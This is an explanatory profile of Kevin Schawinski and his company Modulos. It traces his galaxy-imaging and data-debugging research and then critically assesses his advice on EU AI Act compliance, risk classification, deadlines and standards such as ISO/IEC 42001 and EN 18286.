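# Kevin Schawinski on EU AI Act compliance and operational AI governance

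## From astrophysics to AI governance software

Kevin Schawinski is a former professor of astronomy at ETH Zurich who now advises companies on complying with the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. He co-founded and runs Modulos, a Zurich company that sells software for AI governance, the policies and checks an organisation uses to control its AI. Modulos says regulated companies use the software to document, assess and prove that their AI systems comply. Schawinski argues that the Act is a product safety law and that companies should treat compliance as continuing engineering work. In his view, they should know which AI systems they have, measure the risks, monitor the systems in operation and keep the evidence.

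Schawinski sells what he recommends, so it matters whether a statement comes from him or from his company, Modulos. Some of his advice is available in his own words, mostly in interviews. Modulos has also published accounts of his talks, and its blog has many posts signed only "By Modulos". Since he runs the company, those posts probably reflect his views, but they are company positions and not quotations from him.

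### Galaxies and training data

Schawinski was born in Zurich in 1981, studied physics and mathematics at Cornell and received his doctorate from Oxford in 2008. As a graduate student at Oxford, he founded Galaxy Zoo with the astronomer Chris Lintott. Volunteers classified pictures of galaxies online for the project, which later grew into Zooniverse, a platform for research with volunteers. After a few years at Yale, he became a professor at ETH Zurich in 2012. He held the post until 2018, according to *USA, China, EU* in the Swiss magazine Schweizer Monat.

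In 2017 he and Ce Zhang, a computer scientist at ETH, launched Space.ml, a platform for applying machine learning to astrophysics. It hosted the code for a paper they published that year, which already discussed how a model depends on its training data. That dependence later became the company's main selling point.

When a telescope records a galaxy, the air and the optics smear each point of light into a small blot, whose shape astronomers call the point spread function, and the detector and the night sky add noise. The classical remedy, deconvolution, is meant to undo the smearing mathematically, but it works poorly with noise because many different true images could have produced the same blurred one.

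Schawinski, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Networks recover features in astrophysical images of galaxies*, got around this by teaching a computer what galaxies usually look like. A generative adversarial network is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. One is trained to restore blurred images. The other is trained to distinguish restored images from real ones, which forces the first to produce better restorations. This training needs matched pairs of poor and good images. The team made them by adding simulated blur and noise to good images, so nobody had to prepare the pairs by hand.

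The images showed 4,550 nearby galaxies from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. The team used four levels of blur and five levels of noise, with noise up to ten times the original. They trained on nine tenths of the galaxies, tested on the remaining tenth, and repeated this ten times with a different tenth held back each time.

They measured the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the strongest possible signal with the error in the restored image. The scale is logarithmic, so a gain of ten decibels means a squared error ten times smaller. On very noisy images the network reached 37.2 decibels, while two standard forms of deconvolution reached 19.9 and 18.7. The network's lead over the better of the two corresponds to a squared error about fifty times smaller. With the least blur and no extra noise, the scores were much closer, at 39.6 for the network against 36.2 and 34.7, so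 most of its advantage came from handling noise better.

The restored detail is still an informed guess. When the network draws in a spiral arm, it relies partly on the other galaxies in its training set, and it failed on types that were rare there, such as an edge-on disc warped by another galaxy's gravity. Schawinski and colleagues said that the method cannot reconstruct what it has not learned to recognise. They also warned that very distant galaxies have different shapes, so a network trained only on nearby ones would need other training images. *The DAWES review 10* (2022), a survey of deep learning in galaxy research, calls the work a simple experiment because the researchers had artificially degraded the galaxy images. The review adds that generative models can produce very realistic images that contain artefacts.

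In the paper, the network's average score was 34.6 decibels with five training images, 37.7 with 100 and 37.9 with 2,000, so almost all of the gain came from the first hundred images. But an average barely reflects failures on rare objects, and more pictures of common galaxies would probably not fix them. A credit model that does well overall but badly on a small group of applicants has the same fault, which makes this small result relevant to Schawinski's later career.

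### Modulos and the data-centric argument

Modulos began in 2018 as a spin-off of ETH Zurich. Its current facts page lists Schawinski and Simone Severini as co-founders, while an older page, *Our Vision*, lists Zhang as a co-founder and board member. In an October 2024 interview with Fiddler, *What the EU AI Act Really Means with Kevin Schawinski*, Schawinski recalled that the company started out looking for methods to help people build better models. By early 2022 it was selling such methods under the name "data-centric AI".

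The name reflects the idea that improving the data now helps a model more than changing the algorithm. Software can automatically try many types of model and many settings and keep the best, a technique known as AutoML. Once every team has such tools, changing the algorithm again gains little, but wrong labels, noise and groups of people with too few records in the data still hold the model back. "Bad data imprints its flaws on any model trained on them", Schawinski said in a 2022 Modulos press release for the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. In the platform's launch announcement, which MarTech Series reprinted as *Modulos Launches a Data-Centric AI Platform*, he said that most of the human effort in building AI should go into data quality.

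Others held the same view. MIT's *Data-Centric AI vs. Model-Centric AI*, a course page, argues that a model's reliability in real use depends on the quality of its training data, and reports that OpenAI counted errors in data and labels among its biggest problems in training models such as GPT-3. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) quoted the researcher James Zou predicting that data issues would come to take up most of AI researchers' time. Zou's prediction is less independent support than it looks, because he and Zhang had together released DCBench, a set of test problems for data-centric methods.

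The company itself provided little evidence. It reported in its 2022 release that a model reached 80 percent accuracy after users dealt with the most important 10 percent of the records in a dataset. It did not name the dataset or give the accuracy before the repairs, so nobody can judge how much the repairs achieved.

Zhang's academic work better shows how a computer can find harmful records. In *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024), Karlaš, Dao and colleagues, including Zhang, built a research tool called Datascope. The obvious way to test a record, which is to remove it, retrain the model and see whether accuracy changes, can miss many harmful records. Suppose two records contain the same mistake, and either alone is enough to lower the model's accuracy by ten points. Removing one changes nothing because the other still lowers accuracy by the same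 amount, so both look harmless.

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, avoids this by testing the record in every possible subset of the data. For a record *t* in a dataset *D* of *n* records it is

$$\varphi(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{t\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[u(S\cup\{t\})-u(S)\big]$$

where *u* is the quality of the model, for example its accuracy on a separate set of validation records. The bracket gives the change in quality when *t* joins the subset *S*, and the other terms turn these changes into a weighted average. In the example above each faulty record now scores minus five points, since it does harm in the subsets that lack its twin. Someone repairing the data starts with the lowest scores.

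The sum is hard to compute because the number of subsets doubles with each additional record. For scoring, Karlaš and colleagues replaced the real model with a much simpler one that labels a new case based on the most similar training records. For that model, the sum reduces to a counting problem that a computer can solve quickly. Datascope also traces each record through the steps that prepare the data for training, so the score attaches to the original entry, where a person can correct it.

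The team tested Datascope on datasets with wrong labels, adding errors to half of the labels if a dataset had no human errors already, and repaired the labels in the order Datascope gave. In one test on census data, Datascope computed its scores in about 1.5 seconds, compared with 611 seconds for a standard method that samples subsets at random, and the repairs worked about as well. Repairs that raised accuracy did not always make the model fairer between men and women, so the user has to choose which to aim for.

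These experiments show that the order of repairs matters, but they do not compare better data with a better algorithm, as the company's larger claim did. In an earlier version of the work, *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines*, Karlaš, Dao and colleagues (2022) say that improving the data is often the most practical way to improve a model, but only as a starting observation. Datascope is an open-source research library, so its results are not evidence of how well the Modulos product worked.

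### The turn to the AI Act

In the October 2024 interview, Schawinski said that about three years earlier he and his colleagues had read an early draft of the AI Act and asked what it would mean if it became law. They saw a "fantastic opportunity to build a product" for a time when AI would be a regulated product. He told Fiddler that the governance platform came out of that.

The press releases show a slower change than his 2024 account suggests. In February 2022, some months after the reading he describes, Modulos was still presenting a tool for finding flaws in data, with help on "forthcoming" rules as an added benefit. A year later it launched Data Copilot. The release, reprinted in Hathalyoum's *Data Copilot™ Launch at #MWC23*, still led with errors, noise and bias in training data, and said that finding them would help organisations in high-risk areas work towards compliance. Modulos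 first presented the law as a reason to buy its data tools, and only later made it the product's focus.

The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, works in large part like the EU's rules for medical devices. A provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, must show that a high-risk system meets the requirements before selling it, a procedure called conformity assessment. High-risk systems are those for certain listed uses, many in areas such as hiring and education, and those that serve as safety components of certain regulated products. Deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their work, also have duties. The Act also bans some practices, requires transparency about some uses of AI and sets rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Schawinski singles out two decisions by its drafters: the law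 regulates the product whatever technique it uses, and the duties grow with the risk of the use, so that the same model faces stricter rules when it decides on credit than when it filters spam. He adds that many of the drafters had previously worked on the medical device rules. The comparison fits high-risk systems well but helps less with the bans and the rules for general-purpose models, which are not about certifying a finished product. A 2026 amendment has since postponed the high-risk duties.

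The platform he described in 2024 supplies ready-made sets of controls (specific measures, each with an owner and evidence), a risk management system, and connections to a customer's own monitoring tools. Consultants often help customers set it up. Investors have put in CHF 16.4 million, more than half of it in a CHF 8.7 million round announced in July 2025. "Organizations can no longer treat compliance as an afterthought", Schawinski said in that announcement, which Journal of Cyber Policy carried as *Modulos Raises CHF 8.7M Pre-Series A to Scale AI Governance Platform* (2025). On the company's facts page, its chief executive draws on his first career to say that a company should be able to show its regulator evidence, as a scientist does a peer.

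### Interviews, talks and advisory roles

The Fiddler interview is the best single source for Schawinski's views in his own words. Fiddler sells software for monitoring AI, so host and guest both stood to gain if listeners decided to monitor their AI more. Even so, he was open about what he did not know, such as whether certification to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 would be enough under the Act. Modulos' *How to survive the EU AI Act* (2024) presents an older conversation, from before the Act passed, that also covers AI in astronomy and life in a start-up. In Schweizer Monat, he and Jean-Marc Hensch discussed start-ups and geopolitics under a headline that calls AI regulation an arms race between the United States, China and the EU. Modulos presented its data-centric platform in the Swiss pavilion at the 2022 Mobile World Congress.

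In March 2026 Schawinski taught financial supervisors at the EU Supervisory Digital Finance Academy in Florence. The European Commission set up the academy with the three EU authorities for banking, securities and insurance and the Florence School of Banking and Finance (EU-SDFA, *Creating a Common European Culture of Digital Finance Supervision*). Modulos' *We Train the Regulators. Here's What Financial Institutions Should Know* (2026) describes a 10 March working session on how to tell institutions that govern their AI properly from those that only make a show of compliance. The session covered his "Four Gates", a set of separate checks under the Act, and the case for pricing each risk in euros. Modulos' *Training Europe's Financial Supervisors* (2026) reports two sessions and adds fairness metrics and stress tests to the topics. In it, Schawinski says that compliance frameworks need to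 work in production as well as on paper.

The title "We Train the Regulators" somewhat exaggerates the importance of two sessions. The company's case study cites 27 member states and more than 3,000 supervisors trained, but these figures cover the whole academy, not just Schawinski's audience. The academy's own page gives lower totals of 26 states and over 2,000 people, across more than 56 training activities. It does not list him, so the details of what he taught come only from Modulos.

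His company biography, at the foot of the March 2026 post, describes him as a member of the AI Safety Institute Consortium at NIST, the US standards and measurement agency. The member is his company, Modulos AG, which is one of well over a hundred organisations on the list NIST updated in October 2026. The list names no individuals. In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and turned its focus towards measurement, innovation and the adoption of AI. Organisations join by sending a letter of interest that shows relevant technical ability, and NIST accepts suitable applicants in the order they apply, so membership is not an endorsement of an organisation's advice or products.

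According to the same biography, he contributes to the EU AI Office's code of practice for generative AI and advises the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, on AI. The company's own statement is the only evidence for either role.

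## Finding which duties apply to an AI system, and by when

Schawinski advises companies to start by listing every AI application they have. In an October 2024 interview with Fiddler, he predicted that most would find more than they expected. He then advises them to assess the risk of each one and remove any that the Act bans. Modulos reports that he taught supervisors in Florence to ask for eight things, the first being a complete inventory with a risk classification for every system.

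The AI Act contains no general duty to keep an up-to-date inventory of AI systems, although Modulos' current product page, *EU AI Act compliance, one AI system at a time*, presents one as something the Act asks for. Keeping an inventory is still sound advice, because the Act's duties apply to individual systems and a company cannot classify a system it has overlooked. Keeping the inventory complete is hard because employees can start AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, without asking anyone.

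### What counts as AI

Schawinski told Fiddler that the legal definition of AI is so broad that an if-then rule or a linear regression, which predicts a number by fitting a straight line to data, "could" fall under it. Earlier in the conversation he had said, less carefully, that anyone who builds a product on a simple logistic regression, a formula that turns facts about a case into a probability, is covered.

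The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, according to the amended text reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The system may keep learning after deployment, but does not have to. Most hard cases depend on whether the system "infers". Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

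That mostly settles the case of a single if-then rule. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude database filters and ordinary spreadsheets. But they include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which also run on rules written by people, because these systems draw their own conclusions from the encoded knowledge. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a law-firm blog post on the draft, found no obvious logic behind the examples and said they magnified a contradiction already in the recital.

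It is harder to tell whether a system using regression counts as AI. The guidelines exclude systems that improve or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression", on the ground that these systems do not go beyond basic data processing. Long use of a method can be a sign of this. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that the exclusion covers regression only when it speeds up some other calculation, and that logistic regression used to decide who gets public benefits is still AI. It also points out that the age of a method has nothing to do with whether it infers.

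The council's reading fits the recital better, because the recital lists learning from data as a technique that enables inference, and a logistic regression built on a bank's past loans has learned from data how to score people. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Schawinski's claim that the definition "could" apply is fair for regression but weak for a single if-then rule, and he claims too much when he says "covered" without qualification. A company loses little by listing a borderline system and recording the doubt, since the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements. Schawinski's suggestion to think of "automated decision systems", a phrase more common in the United States, helps because it focuses the search on what the software does.

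### Who is responsible

The steps for a high-risk AI system resemble those for a medical device. The provider states the intended purpose, writes technical documentation and completes the conformity assessment. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which shows that a product meets the applicable EU rules. After the sale, the provider must collect information on how the system performs in use. A change that was not planned in the original assessment can require a new assessment if it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

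AI-based medical devices have to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's medical device rules. Industry groups wanted only the device rules to apply, but the EU's legislators refused, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explained after the political deal of May 2026. The legislators did give the Commission power to lift AI Act requirements that the device rules already cover.

Schawinski's other formula, that the Act regulates the product and not the technology, has two exceptions. The Act's definition of AI depends on how a system works, and its rules for general-purpose models apply however the model is used. Extra duties apply to the largest of these models, currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

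He told Fiddler that a company building on somebody else's model takes on much of the responsibility for it, just as a toy maker could not excuse a dangerous toy by saying that it did not know what one of the parts was. He said that anyone who then licenses the finished product takes on some responsibility too. Article 25 of the Act is stricter. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and takes on all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on such a system, substantially modifies it, or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. For example, a bank that starts scoring loan applicants with a general office chatbot would become a provider.

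In 2024 he doubted that model makers would disclose enough to the companies building on their models. The European Union's 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), partly addresses this concern. When a system gets a new provider in this way, the original provider must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. Suppliers of models and components for high-risk systems must also agree in writing what help they will give. But an original provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk use does not owe the new provider this cooperation, so a company should read the supplier's terms before building.

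Schawinski was right that the Act can apply to a company wherever it has its headquarters. It covers providers anywhere that put systems on the EU market, as well as foreign providers and deployers when the system's output "is used in the Union". He described the second case as output with a "material effect" in the EU, which is a different test. A Canadian bank's decision about a Canadian applicant may affect relatives in Spain without anyone using the output there. His other example, a customer in Germany who can buy the service on an American website, is stronger because supplying a system for use on the EU market is covered whether or not the customer pays.

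### The argument over innovation

Schawinski called it "slightly unfair" to say that the United States invents and the EU regulates. He argued that Europe had clear rules and a clear timetable, while American companies faced a presidential order, agencies already bringing cases and a growing number of state laws. He told nervous start-ups to seek certification early and use it as an advantage over slower competitors.

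The clarity was already limited when he said this. In the same interview he admitted that nobody knew where the high-risk category "critical digital infrastructure" would end. The timetable has since changed, and according to the amendment's preamble, late standards and late national authorities made the burden heavier than expected. According to Spence's *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's lead author, thinks it goes further than necessary in places. Modulos itself estimated in August 2025 that compliance would cost a small or medium-sized company €229,000 to €301,000 and occupy one or two full-time employees. It gave no source, but if the figures are roughly right, the start-ups had reason to be nervous.

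The Good Lobby (2026), an advocacy group, rejects the choice between regulation and innovation. It complains that complicated rules favour large technology companies, which can pay for lawyers and compliance teams, and that a delay does not make the rules simpler. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, a law review article, offers criticism from the opposite side, arguing that grading duties by risk protects human rights less well than the approach of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. None of these sources measures whether the Act has reduced innovation. Schawinski's argument is about certainty, and it was stronger in 2024 than it is now.

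### Four gates instead of a pyramid

Most introductions to the Act show a pyramid with four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Schawinski replaces it with four questions about each system, his Four Gates. An unsigned company post, Modulos' *EU AI Act risk categories explained* (2026), sets them out:

1. Does the system involve a practice that Article 5 prohibits?
2. Is it high-risk under Article 6, either as a safety component of a product covered by Annex I or through a use listed in Annex III?
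3. Does it interact with people, detect emotions or generate content, so that the transparency rules of Article 50 apply?
4. Is there a general-purpose AI model, with duties for its provider under Chapter V?

In his post, Schawinski objects that the pyramid makes each system seem to belong on one level, when several sets of duties can apply to it at once. The Act's text supports him. Article 1 lists the prohibitions, the high-risk requirements, the transparency rules and the rules for general-purpose models separately, and under Article 50(6) the transparency duties do not affect the high-risk requirements. "Limited risk" is a label for systems with only transparency duties. *The EU AI Act Footnotes (1)*, a 2023 blog post, had already made this point before the Act became law.

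That older post was more exact in treating prohibited systems as a separate category. A system that fails the first gate may not be sold or used, so there are no further duties to add up. The fourth gate concerns a model, and its duties fall on the model's provider. Separately from the gates, Article 4 requires providers and deployers of any AI system to support their staff's AI literacy. That duty applies even to those who provide or deploy the spam filter that Modulos passes through all four gates.

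Modulos overstates the harm too. It says the pyramid causes "real compliance failures" but doesn't describe any company that had one. In its comparison table, the pyramid classifies emotion recognition at work as merely high-risk, but anyone using the diagram properly would put it at the top because the practice is banned.

Schawinski's gates are better than the pyramid for deciding what a particular system needs. The pyramid is still a good way to show a board at a glance that the Act bans little, regulates some uses heavily and leaves most AI alone.

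### A chatbot that scores loan applicants

Suppose a software company licenses a language model from another company and uses it to build a chatbot that interviews loan applicants and scores their creditworthiness. A bank then uses the chatbot. Modulos also uses a credit-scoring chatbot as an example.

The Act does not prohibit credit scoring in itself, but the bank should check what the score is based on. Article 5 bans social scoring, which includes judging people by their social behaviour and treating them badly in an unrelated context. The January 2026 post describes the ban as applying to public authorities. The final Act has no such limit, so a private bank that relied on the post could skip a necessary check. The current Modulos page no longer contains the mistake.

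At the second gate the chatbot is high-risk, because Annex III, point 5(b), lists the assessment of creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence decisions, such as those doing narrow procedural tasks, but never those that profile people, as this one does. The software company therefore has to:

- manage risks throughout the system's life (Article 9) and check its data for bias (Article 10);
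- keep technical documentation (Article 11) and logs (Article 12);
- give the bank usable instructions (Article 13) and make human oversight possible (Article 14);
- ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) and run a quality management system (Article 17);
- complete the conformity assessment (Article 43), apply the CE mark (Article 48) and register the system in an EU database (Article 49).

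The provider can do the conformity assessment itself. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems may need an outside body to do it. The bank has fewer duties under Article 26, including following the instructions, assigning people to oversee the system and monitoring how it works. For credit scoring, Article 27 also requires the bank to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. The amendment lets it reuse parts of its data protection assessment for this.

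The third gate adds duties that already apply. Under Article 50, the software company must design the chatbot so that applicants know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The article also requires generated content, including text, to be marked in a machine-readable format, so the company should check whether the chatbot's answers need marking. For a customer chatbot, Modulos lists only the disclosure duty.

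At the fourth gate, Article 53 requires the company behind the language model to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. The bank does not take on these duties by using the chatbot.

The gates can also keep a bank from missing an earlier deadline, an advantage Modulos does not mention. If the bank in this example classifies the chatbot as "high-risk" and looks up only one deadline, it will find December 2027, but the duty to tell applicants about the AI has applied since August 2026.

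### The dates now in force

The EU published the amendment in its Official Journal on 24 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started.

| Duties | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibitions and AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
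| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but older systems had until 2 December 2026 to mark generated content |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual imagery of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment also softened the literacy duty, so a company no longer has to ensure any particular level of knowledge. It narrowed the high-risk category for products by excluding components that only add convenience or efficiency, as long as their failure would not endanger anyone.

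Schawinski's October 2024 timetable was mostly right at the time. He gave the end of January 2025 as the deadline for the prohibitions and staff training, with ten months for the makers of large language models and 22 months for "all" high-risk systems. Even then, the 22-month deadline didn't apply to all high-risk systems, because AI inside regulated products had another year.

His company, Modulos, went much further in *The CE Mark Cliff*, an unsigned post from August 2025. The post treated 2 August 2026 as an absolute limit for selling high-risk systems without a CE mark and promised that there would be no extensions. This had some support, since the Commission had firmly denied any delay the month before. But the post also described how the medical device rules had run into long queues and needed extensions, and Modulos should have been less certain given that precedent.

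By December 2025 there was less excuse for overlooking a delay, because the Commission had proposed making the start of the high-risk duties conditional. The legislators later replaced the condition with fixed dates. Modulos' *Why US companies should care about the EU AI Act* (2025) said that the proposal had not moved the deadline. August 2026 was still the law, but the post misdescribed the proposal, and a company that based its budget on the post would have missed a likely delay.

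The August post also overstated the risk for systems already on sale, calling their exemption a trap that closes as soon as a company retrains its model on new data. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to an older system only after a significant change to its design, and the company may keep selling new units of the same model if the design stays the same. Whether retraining counts as a significant change will depend on what it alters. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

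The company's estimate of the work is still a reason to begin now. It expected a business starting from nothing to need 12 to 18 months, and the new deadline for Annex III uses is 12 months away. The estimate may be high, because the company sells help with the task, but an inventory and a first classification take little enough work to be worth doing either way.

### Buyers and insurers

Schawinski also argued that the market would move faster than the law. He told Fiddler that several large technology companies had ordered their suppliers to get certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, or lose their business. In December 2025, Modulos said that European buyers were putting questions about the Act into tenders and contracts. Neither he nor Modulos named any of these companies. The claims are plausible because a bank that must answer for the AI it uses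 has good reason to question its suppliers. A company can check whether its own customers are doing this by counting how many recent tenders asked for a certificate.

The December post also argues that a competitor could ask a German court to stop the sale of a high-risk system that lacks a CE mark, but it cites no case under the Act. The argument doesn't work for Annex III systems until December 2027, when the CE marking requirement starts to apply to them.

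In its account of the Florence session, Modulos concludes that deployers can no longer pass the risk of AI liability to insurers, but its evidence doesn't establish this. It says that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley "are seeking to exclude" AI liability from corporate policies, and that WR Berkley's exclusion wording covers any actual or alleged use of AI. The post doesn't identify a policy in which any of the three has applied such an exclusion, and even if all three had, they are only part of the market. Modulos has better grounds for asking companies to check their own cover, because an insurer could add an exclusion at the next renewal, well before the high-risk duties apply.

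## Choosing between ISO/IEC 42001, NIST guidance and European standards

By March 2026, Schawinski's company was saying that the most common mistake it saw was assuming that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would satisfy the AI Act. Schawinski had left that possibility open in 2024, and a company whose customers want the certificate may hope it is true.

### What each document covers

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. Clauses 4 to 10 cover areas such as leadership, risk assessment, staff competence and internal audits. An annex lists reference controls, and a company must record why it leaves any out. Accredited certification bodies check the documents, then whether the management system runs as described, and return every year. Modulos' *ISO/IEC 42001 certification for your AI management system* acknowledges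 that "a certified organization can still ship a weak model".

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US agency NIST published in January 2023, is free, voluntary guidance. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and roles, "Map" describes a system and what could go wrong with it, "Measure" tests for those risks, and "Manage" decides which to treat first and how. Nobody certifies companies against it. Schawinski told Fiddler that ISO and NIST both leave a company to assess its own AI's risk, whereas the Act lists high-risk uses.

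EN 18286 is a European standard for the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires from providers of high-risk systems. In *EN 18286*, a webinar for the British standards and certification company BSI, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) pointed out that the standard defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas the ISO 9000 family defines it as meeting the requirements of customers and other interested parties. A recruitment tool that satisfies employers but discriminates against applicants would therefore be of poor quality under EN 18286.

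| Document | What it covers | Who checks | Effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Accredited certification bodies | No presumption of conformity |
| NIST framework | How an organisation handles AI risks | Nobody | No presumption of conformity |
| EN 18286 | How a provider manages quality for a defined set of AI systems | The provider, or an outside body | Presumption of conformity with Article 17(1) |

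ISO/IEC 42001 has also been a European standard since 2026, with "EN" in front of its number, but the new prefix gives a certificate holder no additional protection under the Act. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) confirms that the text has no technical changes, and the Estonian catalogue entry from EVS (2026) does not link it to any EU directive or regulation.

### From "quality signals" to "category error"

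In October 2024 Schawinski told Fiddler that certification was one of the "quality signals to your buyers", much like the security reports that software companies already show their customers. He said that whether it would be enough for the Act was "a political question that doesn't have an answer today".

The question was already less open than that. According to adamleonsmith's newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's AI Office had indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully align with the final Act. Schawinski was still right that the final decision was the Commission's and that it had not yet given legal effect to any standard under the Act.

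In its account of Kevin Schawinski's March 2026 session in Florence, Modulos says that calling ISO/IEC 42001 an AI Act strategy "is a category error". The wording may be a colleague's, since it had appeared five weeks earlier in an unsigned Modulos post, *Your ISO 42001 Certification Won't Make Your AI System Compliant* (2026). The argument is that each high-risk system has to meet the Act's requirements separately, while an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an organisation manages its AI in an orderly way. Such an organisation can still build a system that fails the requirements, so the certificate cannot prove that any system meets them.

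This is consistent with what he said in 2024. A certificate can reassure a buyer without satisfying a regulator, and he had already said in the same interview that the Act regulates the product. He, or at least his company, is now more certain about a question he had left open.

The company's advice on where to start is harder to reconcile with the new position. Modulos' *AI governance frameworks compared* (2024) recommends ISO/IEC 42001 first for companies that need several frameworks, and says that a well-run system under it "produces most of the evidence the EU AI Act asks for". The post is dated October 2024 but mentions a certification from June 2025, so Modulos revised it and kept the claim. If the certificate "solves the wrong problem", according to the February 2026 post, the management system behind it is unlikely to produce most of the evidence the Act asks for.

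The category error argument's distinction between organisation and product is also too sharp. Article 17 itself requires an organisation to run a management system. EN 18286 is a standard for such a system and, according to Naderi and colleagues, not a procedure for assessing products. ISO/IEC 42001 falls short of Article 17 because it omits several of the article's requirements, and it would still fall short if the Act regulated organisations.

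### How presumption of conformity works

A standard gains legal effect in four steps:

1. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard that supports particular requirements of a law.
2. For AI, a joint committee of the organisations CEN and CENELEC, called JTC 21, drafts the text, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it.
3. The Commission reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
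4. From then on, authorities presume that whoever follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

The European Commission has said that the last step makes manufacturers "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding law, which is too broad if a standard covers only part of that law. Under the EU's general framework for product rules, published on EUR-Lex, the Commission or member states can also object when a standard does not fully meet the legal requirements.

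EN 18286 has completed all four steps. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records its adoption on 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal on 14 October, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. That confirms the date Modulos gives. In July, CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it the first harmonised standard for the Act, but providers who followed it gained no presumption of conformity until the October citation.

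The presumption covers only Article 17(1), which lists what a quality management system must contain. The online shop iTeh Standards sells the draft with a general notice that products made to a cited standard are presumed to meet a law's essential requirements (*prEN 18286*, 2026). This is misleading for EN 18286, because the standard covers the provider's procedures, not the performance of any AI system.

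Modulos claims that the presumption "flips the burden of proof", so authorities must show that a provider's quality management is insufficient. The claim is right on one point, which is that an authority can no longer demand that a provider justify the standard's approach to Article 17(1) from first principles, and would need its own grounds for finding that approach inadequate.

But the provider still has to show, with records from its own work, that it follows the standard. If an authority makes a reasoned request, Article 16 also requires the provider to demonstrate that the high-risk system meets the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15. EN 18286 gives no presumption of conformity with those requirements. If an authority suspects that a recruitment tool rejects women unfairly, good quality management will help the provider find its test results, but those results still have to show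 that the tool meets the requirements.

The standards that would help with those requirements are still missing from the Official Journal:

- prEN 18228 on risk management (Article 9);
- prEN 18284 on data quality and governance (Article 10);
- prEN 18229-1 on logging, transparency and human oversight (Articles 12 to 14);
- prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness (Article 15);
- prEN 18282 on cybersecurity (also Article 15).

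The prefix "pr" marks a draft. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) agreed to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026. The Commission will then have to review and cite each one. Until then, a provider can use the drafts or other methods, but it has to justify its choice. Clause 4.4 of EN 18286 requires the provider to record, for each system, how it will meet every requirement and what evidence covers any gaps.

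### A certified company with a recruitment tool

Suppose a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate wants to sell software that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use under the Act. It should first check whether any feature is illegal. Schawinski gave Fiddler the example of interview software that tells the recruiter a candidate is nervous and probably lying. The Act bans emotion recognition at work, even if the company is certified.

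If the tool passes that check, the company can reuse a good deal. Naderi and colleagues compared the two standards and found that they overlap heavily on general management and match least on product controls. BSI sells certification, so it benefits when customers want both, but the comparison is specific enough to check against the texts. The table combines the comparison with Modulos's points about suppliers and changes.

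| Area | What the company can reuse | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| General management | Leadership, roles, training, document control, internal audits | A scope that names the AI systems, and procedures for dealing with authorities |
| Compliance strategy | Nothing specific | A record of which requirements apply to the tool and how it meets each one |
| Design and testing | General process rules | Requirements and tests for this tool |
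| Data | Any data controls it chose from the annex | Mandatory procedures for the tool's data, from collection to deletion |
| Suppliers | Controls on AI from third parties | Written criteria for choosing, monitoring and re-evaluating suppliers |
| Changes | General change procedures, if it has them | A tested plan for retraining and other expected updates |
| After the sale | Reviews of the organisation's performance | Monitoring of the tool in use, and reporting of serious incidents |

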